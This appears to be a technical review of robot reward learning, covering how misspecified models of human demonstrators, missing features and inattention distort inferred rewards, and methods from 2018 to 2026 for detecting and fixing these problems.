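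These are worst cases that require unusual rewards. In the discounting example, the learned reward uses values of −188 and 200 to express a preference of size 1. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't remove the problem, because dividing them all by 200 preserves their ratios. But a learner that can choose only weights for path length, tilt and closeness to the laptop usually cannot penalize one step heavily and cancel that penalty on the next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set contains the true reward. A short feature list can therefore protect against errors in the demonstrator model, although it also makes a missing feature more likely.

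They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can be as damaging. If a person's preferences are very weak, the resulting policy is almost random, and so is the policy for the opposite preferences. A tiny bias is then enough to make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wants. However, their distance measure ignores how strong the preferences are, so it treats this error as large even though reversing a very weak preference may do the person little harm.

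### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They proved that a tiny error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a person who is irrationally drawn to exactly the actions in the data and not to almost identical ones. They consider this unlikely in practice, and looked for conditions that rule it out.

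Let θ* be the true reward parameters, such as the feature weights, and θ̂ the learner's estimate. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those that the model predicts from θ*. This is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Then

expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the parameters move away from the best value, the fit to the data gets worse at least as fast as a quadratic curve with steepness c. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of parameters fits best. Together, these assumptions exclude the pairs of rewards in Skalse and Abate's examples. Moving from the true reward to the learned one in the discounting table does not change the fit, so c would be zero and the bound infinite.

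Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is optimal when the parameter is from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive a limit on D for a person with the wrong discount factor. The limit is proportional to the error, but the constant is large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the limit is about 13. For comparison, a model that assigns 1 percent probability to an action the person takes 99 percent of the time has a divergence of only about 4.5. So the theorem shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

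Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from the flights of ten volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the volunteers and gradually blended it into the learner's model of a near-perfect pilot. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the blended model became more like the volunteers.

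In each of these experiments, however, the learner had to infer only one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the pad. Two very different rewards were therefore unlikely to explain the same behaviour, and there was no other feature for the learner to neglect. Skalse and Abate make the related objection that the theory does not suit most real problems, where more than one reward can tie for the best fit. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by this measure but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

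In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tackle the ambiguity by letting the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. A robotics lab might change the environment by varying an object's friction or mass. Seeing the expert in different environments can expose rewards that explain its behavior in only one of them. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

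Villin and colleagues' main theorems assume an expert who is noisily optimal, with a known noise level. An appendix relaxes this to allow an expert who behaves as if pursuing a slightly wrong reward. The loss from using the learned reward then has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from the expert's wrong reward, and they write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias," but up to constant factors it is no larger than the expert's own loss from pursuing that reward.

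This result assumes that a single wrong reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. It covers an expert who slightly misunderstands the task, but not one whose mistakes look like a different preference in each environment. The wrong reward must also be extremely close to the true one. In the paper's experimental settings, the two sets of weights could differ by only about 0.000005 in the directions that affect behaviour, while the true weights may have a length of up to 1. The proof covers the worst case, so the conclusion may hold more widely.

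The different conclusions come from different assumptions:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues | Villin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the learner considers | Any reward function, in the discount and transition results | Parameters with a single best fit and a sharp peak | Weighted sums of known features |
| Errors the person can make | Any | Any, but larger errors loosen the bound | Only those that look like one nearby reward everywhere |
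| How they measure the damage | Worst-case difference in the ranking of policies | Average distance between parameters | Lost reward in the worst environment |
| Effect of a small error | Can be as bad as learning an unrelated reward | At most proportional to the error | At most proportional to the expert's own loss |

### How inattention looks like indifference

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who overestimates what a person knows may conclude that the person doesn't value something, when the person only lacked the information to get it. Inattention can mislead a learner in the same way.

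Suppose the person carrying the cup has the usual true weights of 1, 2 and 1 and chooses noisily with β = 1. But in four sessions out of five, the person is too busy keeping the cup upright to think about the laptop, and acts as if the laptop's weight in the cost function were zero.

| Sessions | Straight past the laptop | Wide detour | Tight detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
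| Distracted | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| All together | 76.9% | 22.0% | 1.1% |

A maximum-entropy learner includes all three features but assumes that the person always pays attention. If the path-length weight is fixed at 1, a tilt weight of 2 and a laptop weight of 0.29 match the last row exactly. The tilt weight is correct, but the laptop weight is less than a third of its true value. More sessions of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around this wrong value.

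The wide detour has the lowest learned cost only if the laptop weight is above 0.5, so the planner always sends the arm straight past the laptop, at a true cost of 18. Even the distracted person did better, averaging 17.3, because they still went around the laptop in some sessions. The person would have to be attentive in slightly more than half of the sessions to raise the learned weight above 0.5.

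The milder theorems do little to limit the error here. The divergence between the learner's model and this person's behaviour is high, about 1.9, so Hong and colleagues' bound allows a large error. The behaviour also doesn't satisfy Villin and colleagues' assumption. On another table, where the straight route has a closeness of 3 instead of 6, the same habits would lead the learner to infer a laptop weight of 0.38. A learner that compared the two tables could detect that no single weight fits both.

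## 2018 to 2026: detecting that a feature is missing

The simplest way to check a learned cost is to optimise it, add up the features of the resulting behaviour, and compare the totals with the demonstrator's. Suppose again that the arm learned its cost while the laptop was in a far corner, and someone has since moved it to the middle of the table. The person has the usual true weights and chooses noisily with β = 1.

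| | Path length | Tilt | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's average | 12.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Arm's optimised route | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Comparing the values in the last column reveals the problem immediately, but only if somebody has measured closeness. An engineer with only the first two columns sees that the person's paths are about 28 percent longer than the arm's. The person may be going out of their way for something that isn't on the list, or may just be clumsy. Recording more features than the cost function uses makes the check more useful, but the check still can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to record.

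The totals can also match when the learned cost is wrong. For the learner that mistook detours around the laptop for a preference for long paths, the comparison reveals no error until a longer route becomes available.

### Low confidence as a warning

Bobu and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require measuring the missing feature. Most learners fix β, the number that sets how closely a person's choices track cost. In work that they first presented in 2018 and extended in 2020, Bobu and colleagues treat β as unknown and infer it together with the weights θ. After a demonstration τ, the probability of each pair is

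P(θ, β | τ) ∝ P(θ, β) · exp(−β θ·Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(τ′))

where Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals. The sum runs over 1,500 alternative trajectories τ′, each of which a planner computed by optimising a random mix of the listed features. The learner considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weight vectors have length one, which makes β comparable across candidates.

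For a given set of weights, the derivative of the demonstration's log-probability with respect to β is the average cost of the model's trajectories minus the cost of the demonstrated one, so the best β makes the two equal. If the demonstration has a much lower cost than most alternatives, β must be high to bring the average down to that level. If its cost is equal to or higher than that of a typical alternative, the lowest available β fits best. A low β for every candidate set of weights therefore means that no weighting of the listed features gives the person's movement a lower cost than a typical alternative.

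Bobu and colleagues compare the demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body with two that the listed features can explain. The features are again efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

| Demonstration | Weights the learner favours | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum for staying close to the table | All weight on distance from the table | Highest available |
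| A real person trying to stay close to the table | The same, with less certainty | Moderately high |
| Computed optimum for staying away from the person's body, which is not a listed feature | None in particular | Lowest available |

In the third case, β is so low that the demonstration barely changes the learner's beliefs about the weights, which is sensible when it can't explain the movement. A robot could also stop and ask for help if β is below a threshold for every candidate. The threshold has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated demonstrations.

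Twelve people then guided a real arm. When the goal was to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1. When the goal was to keep the cup away from the person's body, confidence was low for every candidate, and pooling the demonstrations lowered it further.

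Two other tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, and the learner concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. The laptop feature had taken on weight that belonged to the missing feature (borrowed weight), and because confidence was high, there was no warning. The test with the table produced the opposite error, a false alarm. The listed feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every waypoint, so the optimal movement was to drop straight to the tabletop and stay there. People lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the right feature was on the list. With all 12 demonstrations, the learner found the right weights.

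### Learning from a push

People also correct robots by pushing them while they move. A push contains much less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it almost immediately. For this case, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, k is its number of dimensions, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer to the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who twists the gripper to level the cup may also lower it a little, but a smaller push would have lowered it by the same amount, so β is low.

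The learner uses β to estimate the probability p that a listed feature explains the push. It then changes the weights by p times the amount used in ordinary learning from corrections, so the robot ignores the push when p = 0.

To calibrate p, the researchers collected pushes from 12 more people whose intentions they knew. β was significantly higher when the person was correcting a listed feature (p-value 0.0017). Pushes aimed at unlisted features still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as a correction to the listed features would have learned from these side effects.

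Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list. Each person tried a robot with a fixed β and one that estimated β.

| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
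| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β. They did not rate that robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only kept the robot from learning the wrong thing and gave it no way to learn the missing feature.

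### When a rich set of candidates hides the gap

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method may be that the effect of a missing feature can look like slight noise. The problem gets worse with more candidate cost functions, or more flexible ones, because a wrong one is then more likely to fit.

A learner can fail to detect a missing feature even when there are few routes to choose from. Suppose its only features are path length and tilt, and that of the three routes across the table, a person always takes the wide detour. A candidate cost function that depends only on tilt gives the straight route and the wide detour the same cost, and the tight detour a higher one. At high β, it predicts the wide detour half of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. The learner therefore ends up with high confidence in a cost function that ignores both path length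 and the laptop.

More data can help if it is varied. A wrong candidate may explain any single demonstration, but it is less likely to explain demonstrations from many different starting points and layouts. Even with varied data, a low β can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

### The distance to the nearest optimal movement

β only has meaning within a model of how people choose. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, proposed a test that needs no such model. It comes from research on human movement, where scientists guess that people minimise some mix of costs such as mechanical energy and jerkiness, and would like to know whether their list of costs is any good.

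The test treats a movement as a single point y with many coordinates. For each mix of the listed costs f₁ to f_m, some movement x is optimal. The test finds the optimal movement nearest to the observed one:

p* = min ‖y − x‖², over all x that minimise α₁f₁ + … + α_m f_m for some weights α

The weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1. If p* is zero, some mix explains the movement perfectly. If p* is large, no mix explains it well.

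Suppose, for example, that a movement has one free waypoint, with two coordinates in centimetres. The first listed cost is the squared distance from (0, 0) and the second is the squared distance from (4, 0). The best waypoint for any mix of the two is a weighted average of these points, so the optimal waypoints form the line segment between them. A person who goes through (2, 3) is 3 centimetres from the segment, and no choice of weights can reduce that distance. If the person was avoiding a laptop, adding a third cost for that, with its minimum at (2, 4), turns the segment into a triangle that contains (2, 3).

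The test detects a missing feature only if that feature pushes the movement in a direction that the listed costs cannot. In the same example, if the unlisted concern had moved the waypoint from (2, 0) to (1, 0), the distance would still be zero, because a different mix of the two listed costs explains the new position.

Computing p* exactly is usually impractical, so Bečanović and colleagues bound it from both sides. Any movement that is optimal for some mix gives an upper bound, and a local search over the weights improves it. The lower bound is harder to find because, with quadratic costs, the condition for x to be optimal contains products of unknown weights and unknown coordinates. The researchers replace each product with a new variable and arrange these variables in a matrix. They require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and that some simple inequalities hold, conditions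 that the actual products always meet. The relaxed problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. It allows every solution the original problem allowed, plus some others, so its minimum cannot be higher than p*.

A researcher can reject the list of costs if the lower bound is above the largest acceptable error. A large upper bound is not enough, because the search may have missed a better mix of those costs.

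In an example with two coordinates and five quadratic costs, Bečanović and colleagues scattered 100 points around a movement that no mix of the costs could explain. The average lower bound on the distance was 3.78, and the local search gave 4.09, the same as the true distance found by brute force. An older and faster method, which looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions, gave an average distance of 6.98, so judging the list of costs by that method would make it look much worse than it is.

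These are toy examples, and the researchers left tests on human data for later. The lower bound also requires convex costs. This rules out the usual robotics feature for closeness to a laptop, which peaks above the laptop and decreases in every direction. Someone still has to choose how much error to accept, and in practice that error includes measurement error (several degrees for the hip joint in walking) and the person's own clumsiness. A clumsy movement can be far from every optimal one even if the list of features is complete.

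Benac and colleagues apply a related idea to medical records with missing measurements. They first fit an ordinary neural-network reward and freeze it. They then look for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. In their experiments, the adjustments grew in proportion to the missing information and changed little when only unimportant features were missing.

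This approach assumes that the doctors are good at their jobs. It treats decisions that other methods would attribute to error as evidence of missing information. It works best for information that varies between patients. If a laptop stood in the same place in every session, the frozen network could learn to avoid that part of the table, and no adjustments would be necessary.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

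A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. The usual approach is to ask for more demonstrations and fit a neural network to them, but each demonstration mixes information about many features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the person teaches the feature directly. If β is low after a correction, the robot asks for *feature traces*, in which the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

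The person never has to put a number on the feature. The robot only assumes that it decreases along the way, which makes every pair of states in the trace a comparison. A trace with 30 states contains 435 pairs. A small neural network φ learns from them by raising the probability that the earlier state s has more of the feature than the later state s′:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

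The training data also treat the starting points of all traces as equal, and likewise the end points, so that the traces share a scale. The robot then adds φ to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it could not explain, and updates the weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes the reward from the raw state. They used a real robot arm and three tasks, each with one feature missing from the list. The deep learner also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the feature traces did. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. The deep learner did not improve consistently with more demonstrations, and its results depended heavily on which ones it received.

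Twelve people who were new to the method then taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those the deep learner produced from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. However, the researchers had told the participants which feature to teach. In practice, the person has to work out what the robot lacks, and a concern such as comfort may be hard to express as a movement from where it is strong to where it is weak.

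The advantage also shrinks when people have more to teach. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, people taught all the features from scratch, and rewards learned with novices' features were no longer reliably better than the deep learner's. Even with experts teaching, the networks had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because the two were accidentally correlated, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of them.

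### Doing without a feature list

Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* doesn't use a feature list, and instead trains a neural network to give each state a reward. The program slightly deforms each demonstrated path and trains the network to score the original above the deformed copies. The network also learns to score each correction above deformed copies of it and above the piece of movement that the person replaced. If a person ranks two movements, the network learns to rank them in the same order.

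The experiment compared this method with learning from feature traces and with an older method that assumes a complete feature list. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, giving 20 demonstrations and corrections for each. The score was *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best movement and the one the robot learned.

| Features the robot knows | Staying close to the table | Avoiding the laptop | Keeping the cup upright |
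|---|---|---|---|
| All | No significant difference | Network worse than feature traces, similar to the older method | Network worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Network better than feature traces, no significant difference from the older method | Network better than both | Network better than both |
| None | Network better than both | Network better than both | Network better than both |

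When the feature set was incomplete, the feature-trace method performed worse than Mehta and Losey's network, even though it received ten extra traces for every missing feature. The apparent conflict with Bobu and colleagues' results may arise because their deep learner had only demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's network also learned from corrections to its own attempts. Corrections are probably more informative because they show where the network's current reward is wrong.

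Another experiment shows that a missing feature can make additional feedback harmful. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people with random preferences over three features. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two movements was better. A learner that knew all three features beat the neural network. A learner that knew only two got worse as it received more answers, because it treated answers about the third feature as information about the other two, and by the end it performed worse than the network.

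The network has no built-in limits on what it can learn, and Mehta and Losey say they cannot guarantee safe behaviour unless a designer adds constraints on, for example, speed or workspace. They assume that people's inputs are, on average, better than the alternatives. A teacher who can't reach the far side of the table will therefore mislead the network, as they would a learner with a feature list.

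### Whether a neural network removes the problem

*Inducing Structure* points out that a learner's inputs limit which rewards it can represent, whatever function it applies to them. A neural network that isn't given the laptop's position, for example, can't learn to avoid a laptop that moves around.

If the laptop's position is among the inputs, the network can represent the preference, but the demonstrations may fit other preferences equally well. The feature is then under-demonstrated rather than missing, so better data can solve the problem. But the problem is also harder to detect, because a flexible network can find some function that fits almost any small set of demonstrations. β therefore stays high and the nearest optimal movement is close by, whether or not the function involves the laptop.

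Recent work on robots suggests that networks trained on little data often rely on details unrelated to the demonstrator's intention. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The network's input is 19 numbers, which describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the objects and the person.

Hwang and colleagues address this by asking the person for an instruction as well as a demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop." A language model marks which of the 19 inputs matter for that instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to each of the other inputs in turn and penalises the network if the reward changes. If the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person meant. They report results up to 15 percent better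 than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data.

If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the penalty will push the network to neglect the laptop. Hwang and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs partly because the demonstrations can still outweigh a penalty. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) also trace failures in new environments to accidental correlations in the training data. They use a language model to infer what the person was trying to do, then match each new state to a training state that is equivalent for that purpose.

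*Beyond Pixels* (2026) presents a method that learns a reward as a short symbolic program from as few as five demonstrations, and compares it with a neural reward on the same inputs. With five demonstrations, replacing the program with a neural network lowered the score for ranking behaviour in unfamiliar conditions from 0.57 to 0.52. The score for telling good behaviour from bad in familiar conditions fell further, from 0.80 to 0.60. The symbolic program also needed varied data, and generalised much worse when the demonstrations covered less of the space.

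More data improves a neural reward in the states the data cover. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses states labelled with their rewards to train a network to infer a reward from demonstrations, including poor ones. The network did well whenever the demonstrations made the goal clear. But if the labelled states did not cover everywhere a policy might go, it sometimes inferred a reward that a policy could exploit. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations would not solve this, because the method is meant to work with demonstrations that are not worth copying.

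A neural network has no separate weight for distance to the laptop that an engineer could inspect, but the engineer can still compare feature totals by optimising the network's reward in a new layout, measuring how close the arm comes to the laptop, and comparing that with a person's demonstration in the same layout. Checks that do not depend on a poor fit are more useful for such flexible models. Merker and colleagues propose one based on how much each feature varies between demonstrations.

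## 2026: telling indifference from a poor demonstration

If a person guides the arm past the laptop at a different distance each time, either they don't care about the laptop or they care but were too busy with the cup to show it. The robot should ignore the laptop in the first case and avoid it in the second. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed that the robot work out which features the demonstrations leave ambiguous and ask the person about those.

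### Why the demonstrations cannot settle it

In Merker and colleagues' demonstrator model, each feature has its own attention level, βᵢ, in place of the single β that Bobu and colleagues inferred. Written with costs, the model is

P(τ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ))

Only the product of attention and weight affects the fit. If the person pays no attention to the laptop, laptop weights of 0, 1 and 600 fit equally well, however many demonstrations the person gives.

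Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a robot cannot tell indifference to a feature from a poor demonstration without an assumption about the person. Merker and colleagues assume that people will attend to a feature if the robot asks them to.

### From variance to a question

To decide what to ask about, they look at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who is carefully controlling a feature should produce similar values each time, while a feature that nobody is controlling should wander. For n demonstrations, the variance of feature i is

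sᵢ² = Σⱼ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1)

where φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average. A variance means little by itself, because features have different units and some vary more than others in any task. Merker and colleagues therefore compare it with simulations:

1. For every subset of the features, simulate a demonstrator who attends closely to the features in the subset (β = 80) and ignores the rest (β = 0). Generate 20 demonstrations from each.
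2. Draw 10 of the 20 at random and compute each feature's variance. Repeat this 500 times.
3. For each feature, fit one distribution to the variances from demonstrators who attended to it and another to those from demonstrators who ignored it.
4. For every possible set of under-demonstrated features, compute how probable the person's actual variances are, and pick the most probable set.

The last step treats the variances as independent. If every set is also equally likely beforehand, the search becomes a separate decision for each feature. The robot flags a feature if its variance fits the "ignored" distribution better than the "attended" one.

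Ten demonstrations are enough only if the two distributions differ greatly. Suppose feature totals are normally distributed and ignoring a feature doubles the variance of its total. By a rough calculation, the test would then wrongly flag an attended feature about 19 percent of the time and miss an ignored one about 28 percent of the time. If ignoring the feature quadruples the variance, these error rates fall to about 5 and 10 percent.

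The robot then uses a fixed template to tell the person which features it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them. It fits one set of weights to both batches of demonstrations, but assumes that attention to the flagged features was low in the first batch and high in the second, and the reverse for the other features.

The method can distinguish indifference from inattention by asking the person about a specific feature. Suppose the robot asks about the laptop, and the person gives five more demonstrations while thinking only about the laptop. According to the model, an indifferent person now picks each of the three routes a third of the time, while someone with a laptop weight of 1 almost never goes straight past the laptop. The chance that all five demonstrations avoid the straight route is 13 percent for the indifferent person and 99 percent for the person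 with a weight of 1.

Those five demonstrations would fit a laptop weight of 600 just as well, so they show that the person cares about the laptop but not how much. The relative weight of closeness and path length is also uncertain, because the model never assumes that the person attended carefully to both at once. This estimate depends partly on the attention levels, which Merker and colleagues tuned on simulated feedback.

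### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated seven-joint arm carrying a coffee cup. The simulated person cared about distance from a laptop, distance from a human, height above the table and keeping the cup upright, but ignored one or two of these features in the first 10 demonstrations. The robot could then request up to five more. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, divided by the range of true rewards in the test set. Every result is an average over five random seeds.

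When the person had ignored one feature, the method did better than asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases, and nearly as well as a version that was given the ignored feature. When the person had ignored two features, the method still had an advantage, but its size depended on the pair. Height above the table needed little correction, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

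In a harder version, the list also included distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, none of which mattered to the person. The language model GPT-5.2 judged each feature in advance, and the robot dropped any that a typical person would not consider necessary. With this filter, the method matched or beat random questions for every combination of ignored features. However, the model's instructions were to reject any feature whose relevance was unclear, so the robot would never ask about the fork, even if someone had an unusual but real concern about it.

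These tests suit the method well because the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, as did the demonstrators used for the reference distributions. The test trajectories also came from the same collection as the training ones, so the score does not show what would happen if a planner searched freely for the best movement under the learned reward.

### The study with twelve people

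Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. The researchers told participants about all four goals and reminded them before each condition. Each person gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks, one about the human and one about the laptop, under three conditions. Depending on the condition, the robot gave no guidance, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how the score changed.

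| Before the demonstrations, the robot | Average change in score, both tasks | Average distance from laptop, laptop task | Spread of participants' averages, laptop task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 0.378 | 0.062 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 0.360 | 0.109 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 0.380 | 0.137 |

The advantage of naming the feature is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The gain of 0.021 is about 2 percent of the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. In the other two conditions, the additional demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

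The gain also depends on the different attention levels in the fit, which the researchers used only when the robot had named a feature. When they gave all demonstrations the same attention levels, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used the different levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p at least 0.183). So the study doesn't establish that an explanation leads people to give more useful demonstrations. Merker and colleagues argue that using different levels is justified only if the robot has told the person what to focus on. That seems right, but it means the explanation helped mainly by indicating how the learner should interpret the data.

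In response to the explanations, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. But their average distance from the laptop hardly changed, because they understood the request in different ways. Some tried to show a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

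Explanations did not significantly reduce people's reported workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching the robot said it was easier to correct an existing path than to start from nothing.

The explanation named the correct feature every time, so the study did not test whether variance can identify under-demonstrated features in real people's demonstrations. It also did not test whether the method can recognise indifference, because everyone knew that all four features mattered. In the simulations, the only features with a true weight of zero were the four distractors, which the language model was meant to remove before the robot asked anything.

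### When low variance is misleading

If the laptop is in a far corner in every session, the closeness feature is always zero, so its variance is also zero. A feature that the person never needed to control can therefore look like one they controlled perfectly. Merker and colleagues list constant features among the causes of poor demonstrations, yet their test treats low variance as a sign of a good demonstration.

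The outcome depends on the scene in the reference simulations. If the simulated laptop is in the middle of the table, zero variance fits the "attended" distribution better, and the robot asks nothing. If the simulated laptop is in the corner too, both distributions collapse to zero and the test cannot distinguish them. An engineer could catch the second problem by checking whether the distributions overlap.

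A neglected feature can also have low variance if the listed features determine it. On the three-route table, closeness is 6 on the straight route and 0 on the others. With β = 1 on path length and tilt, its variance is as follows:

| Attention to the laptop | Average closeness | Variance of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Never | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| In one session out of five | 4.6 | 6.4 |

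A person who never thinks about the laptop takes the short route past it almost every time, so their demonstrations are about as consistent as a careful person's. Variance can therefore be used to detect wavering attention here, but not complete neglect. It would detect neither in the earlier Gaussian illustration, where a cost shifts a feature's average but leaves its spread unchanged. Random start and goal positions, as in Merker and colleagues' simulation, probably help, because the shortest path then passes the laptop at many distances. In the three-route example, it would help to compare the demonstrations' averages, as well as their variances, with those of the simulations.

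Consistent demonstrations can also be inaccurate. Someone who misjudges depth in the same way every time will show low variance around the wrong distance, so the robot will have no reason to ask.

Robotics researchers looked for consistency across demonstrations long before 2026. In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard give the example of a robot that learns to drop a ball into a basket. In the demonstrations, the ball starts in different places but the basket never moves, so the robot learns to move its hand to a fixed position in the room. If somebody later moved the basket, the robot would drop the ball in the wrong place.

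Pais Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues handle constant features differently in *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations*. They subtract a variable's variance across demonstrations from its variance within a short stretch of one demonstration. A variable scores highly only if it changes during the task and does so in the same way each time. Closeness to a laptop in the corner would score zero, so it would not count as important. The tilt of a cup held perfectly level would also score zero, even though the task requires keeping it constant.

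Changing the scene can distinguish these two constants, which no formula can do from the numbers alone. In one experiment, Pais Ureche and colleagues recorded 18 demonstrations of grating vegetables, with the grater and bowl in three arrangements. Likewise, if the laptop is in a new place each session, a steady distance from it is much better evidence that the person is controlling that distance.

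Treating attention as all or nothing causes a different error. Economists have encountered it in surveys that ask people to choose between options, such as journeys with different prices and durations. Many models assume that each person either ignores an attribute, such as price, or gives it one fixed weight. One earlier such analysis implied that 90 percent of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that these models misclassify people who give an attribute a low weight as ignoring it. When they allowed weights to vary more freely in three datasets, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, a study of health surveys, still leaves separating differences in preference from differences in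 attention to future research.

Merker and colleagues' test might similarly flag a feature that the person attended to but considers minor. Usually the only harm would be an unnecessary question, but the learner would then also give little weight to what the first demonstrations showed about that feature.

### Asking which of two movements is better

A person who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again when the robot asks for more. In October 2026, the same researchers proposed asking the person to compare two movements instead. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from the same diagnosis of the demonstrations and uses it to revise the robot's beliefs about each weight:

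| Diagnosis of the feature | Belief about its weight before the first question |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Under-demonstrated | No preference for any value |
| Irrelevant, according to a language model | Close to zero, more firmly if the model is more certain |

Without this revision, a robot may start with a confident but wrong belief that the person doesn't care about the laptop, and use its first questions to correct that belief.

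To predict answers, the robot applies the usual exponential model to just the two movements, with each feature multiplied by its attention level. It then asks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. For example, suppose the robot knows the weights for path length and tilt, and assigns equal probability to a laptop weight of 0 or 2, which is one bit of uncertainty. Asking the person to choose between the straight route and the wide detour would remove about 0.86 bits on average. Asking them to choose between the two detours would remove none, because neither comes near the laptop.

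The researchers tested this in simulation with the coffee task and with a robot that carries a utensil past a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant and four irrelevant features, and the simulated demonstrator ignored one or two of the relevant ones, giving 20 combinations in all. The researchers mainly compared the new method with standard active learning, which also picks the most informative question but keeps its original beliefs from the demonstrations. The new method scored 13.0 percent higher on average after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in the stove scene.

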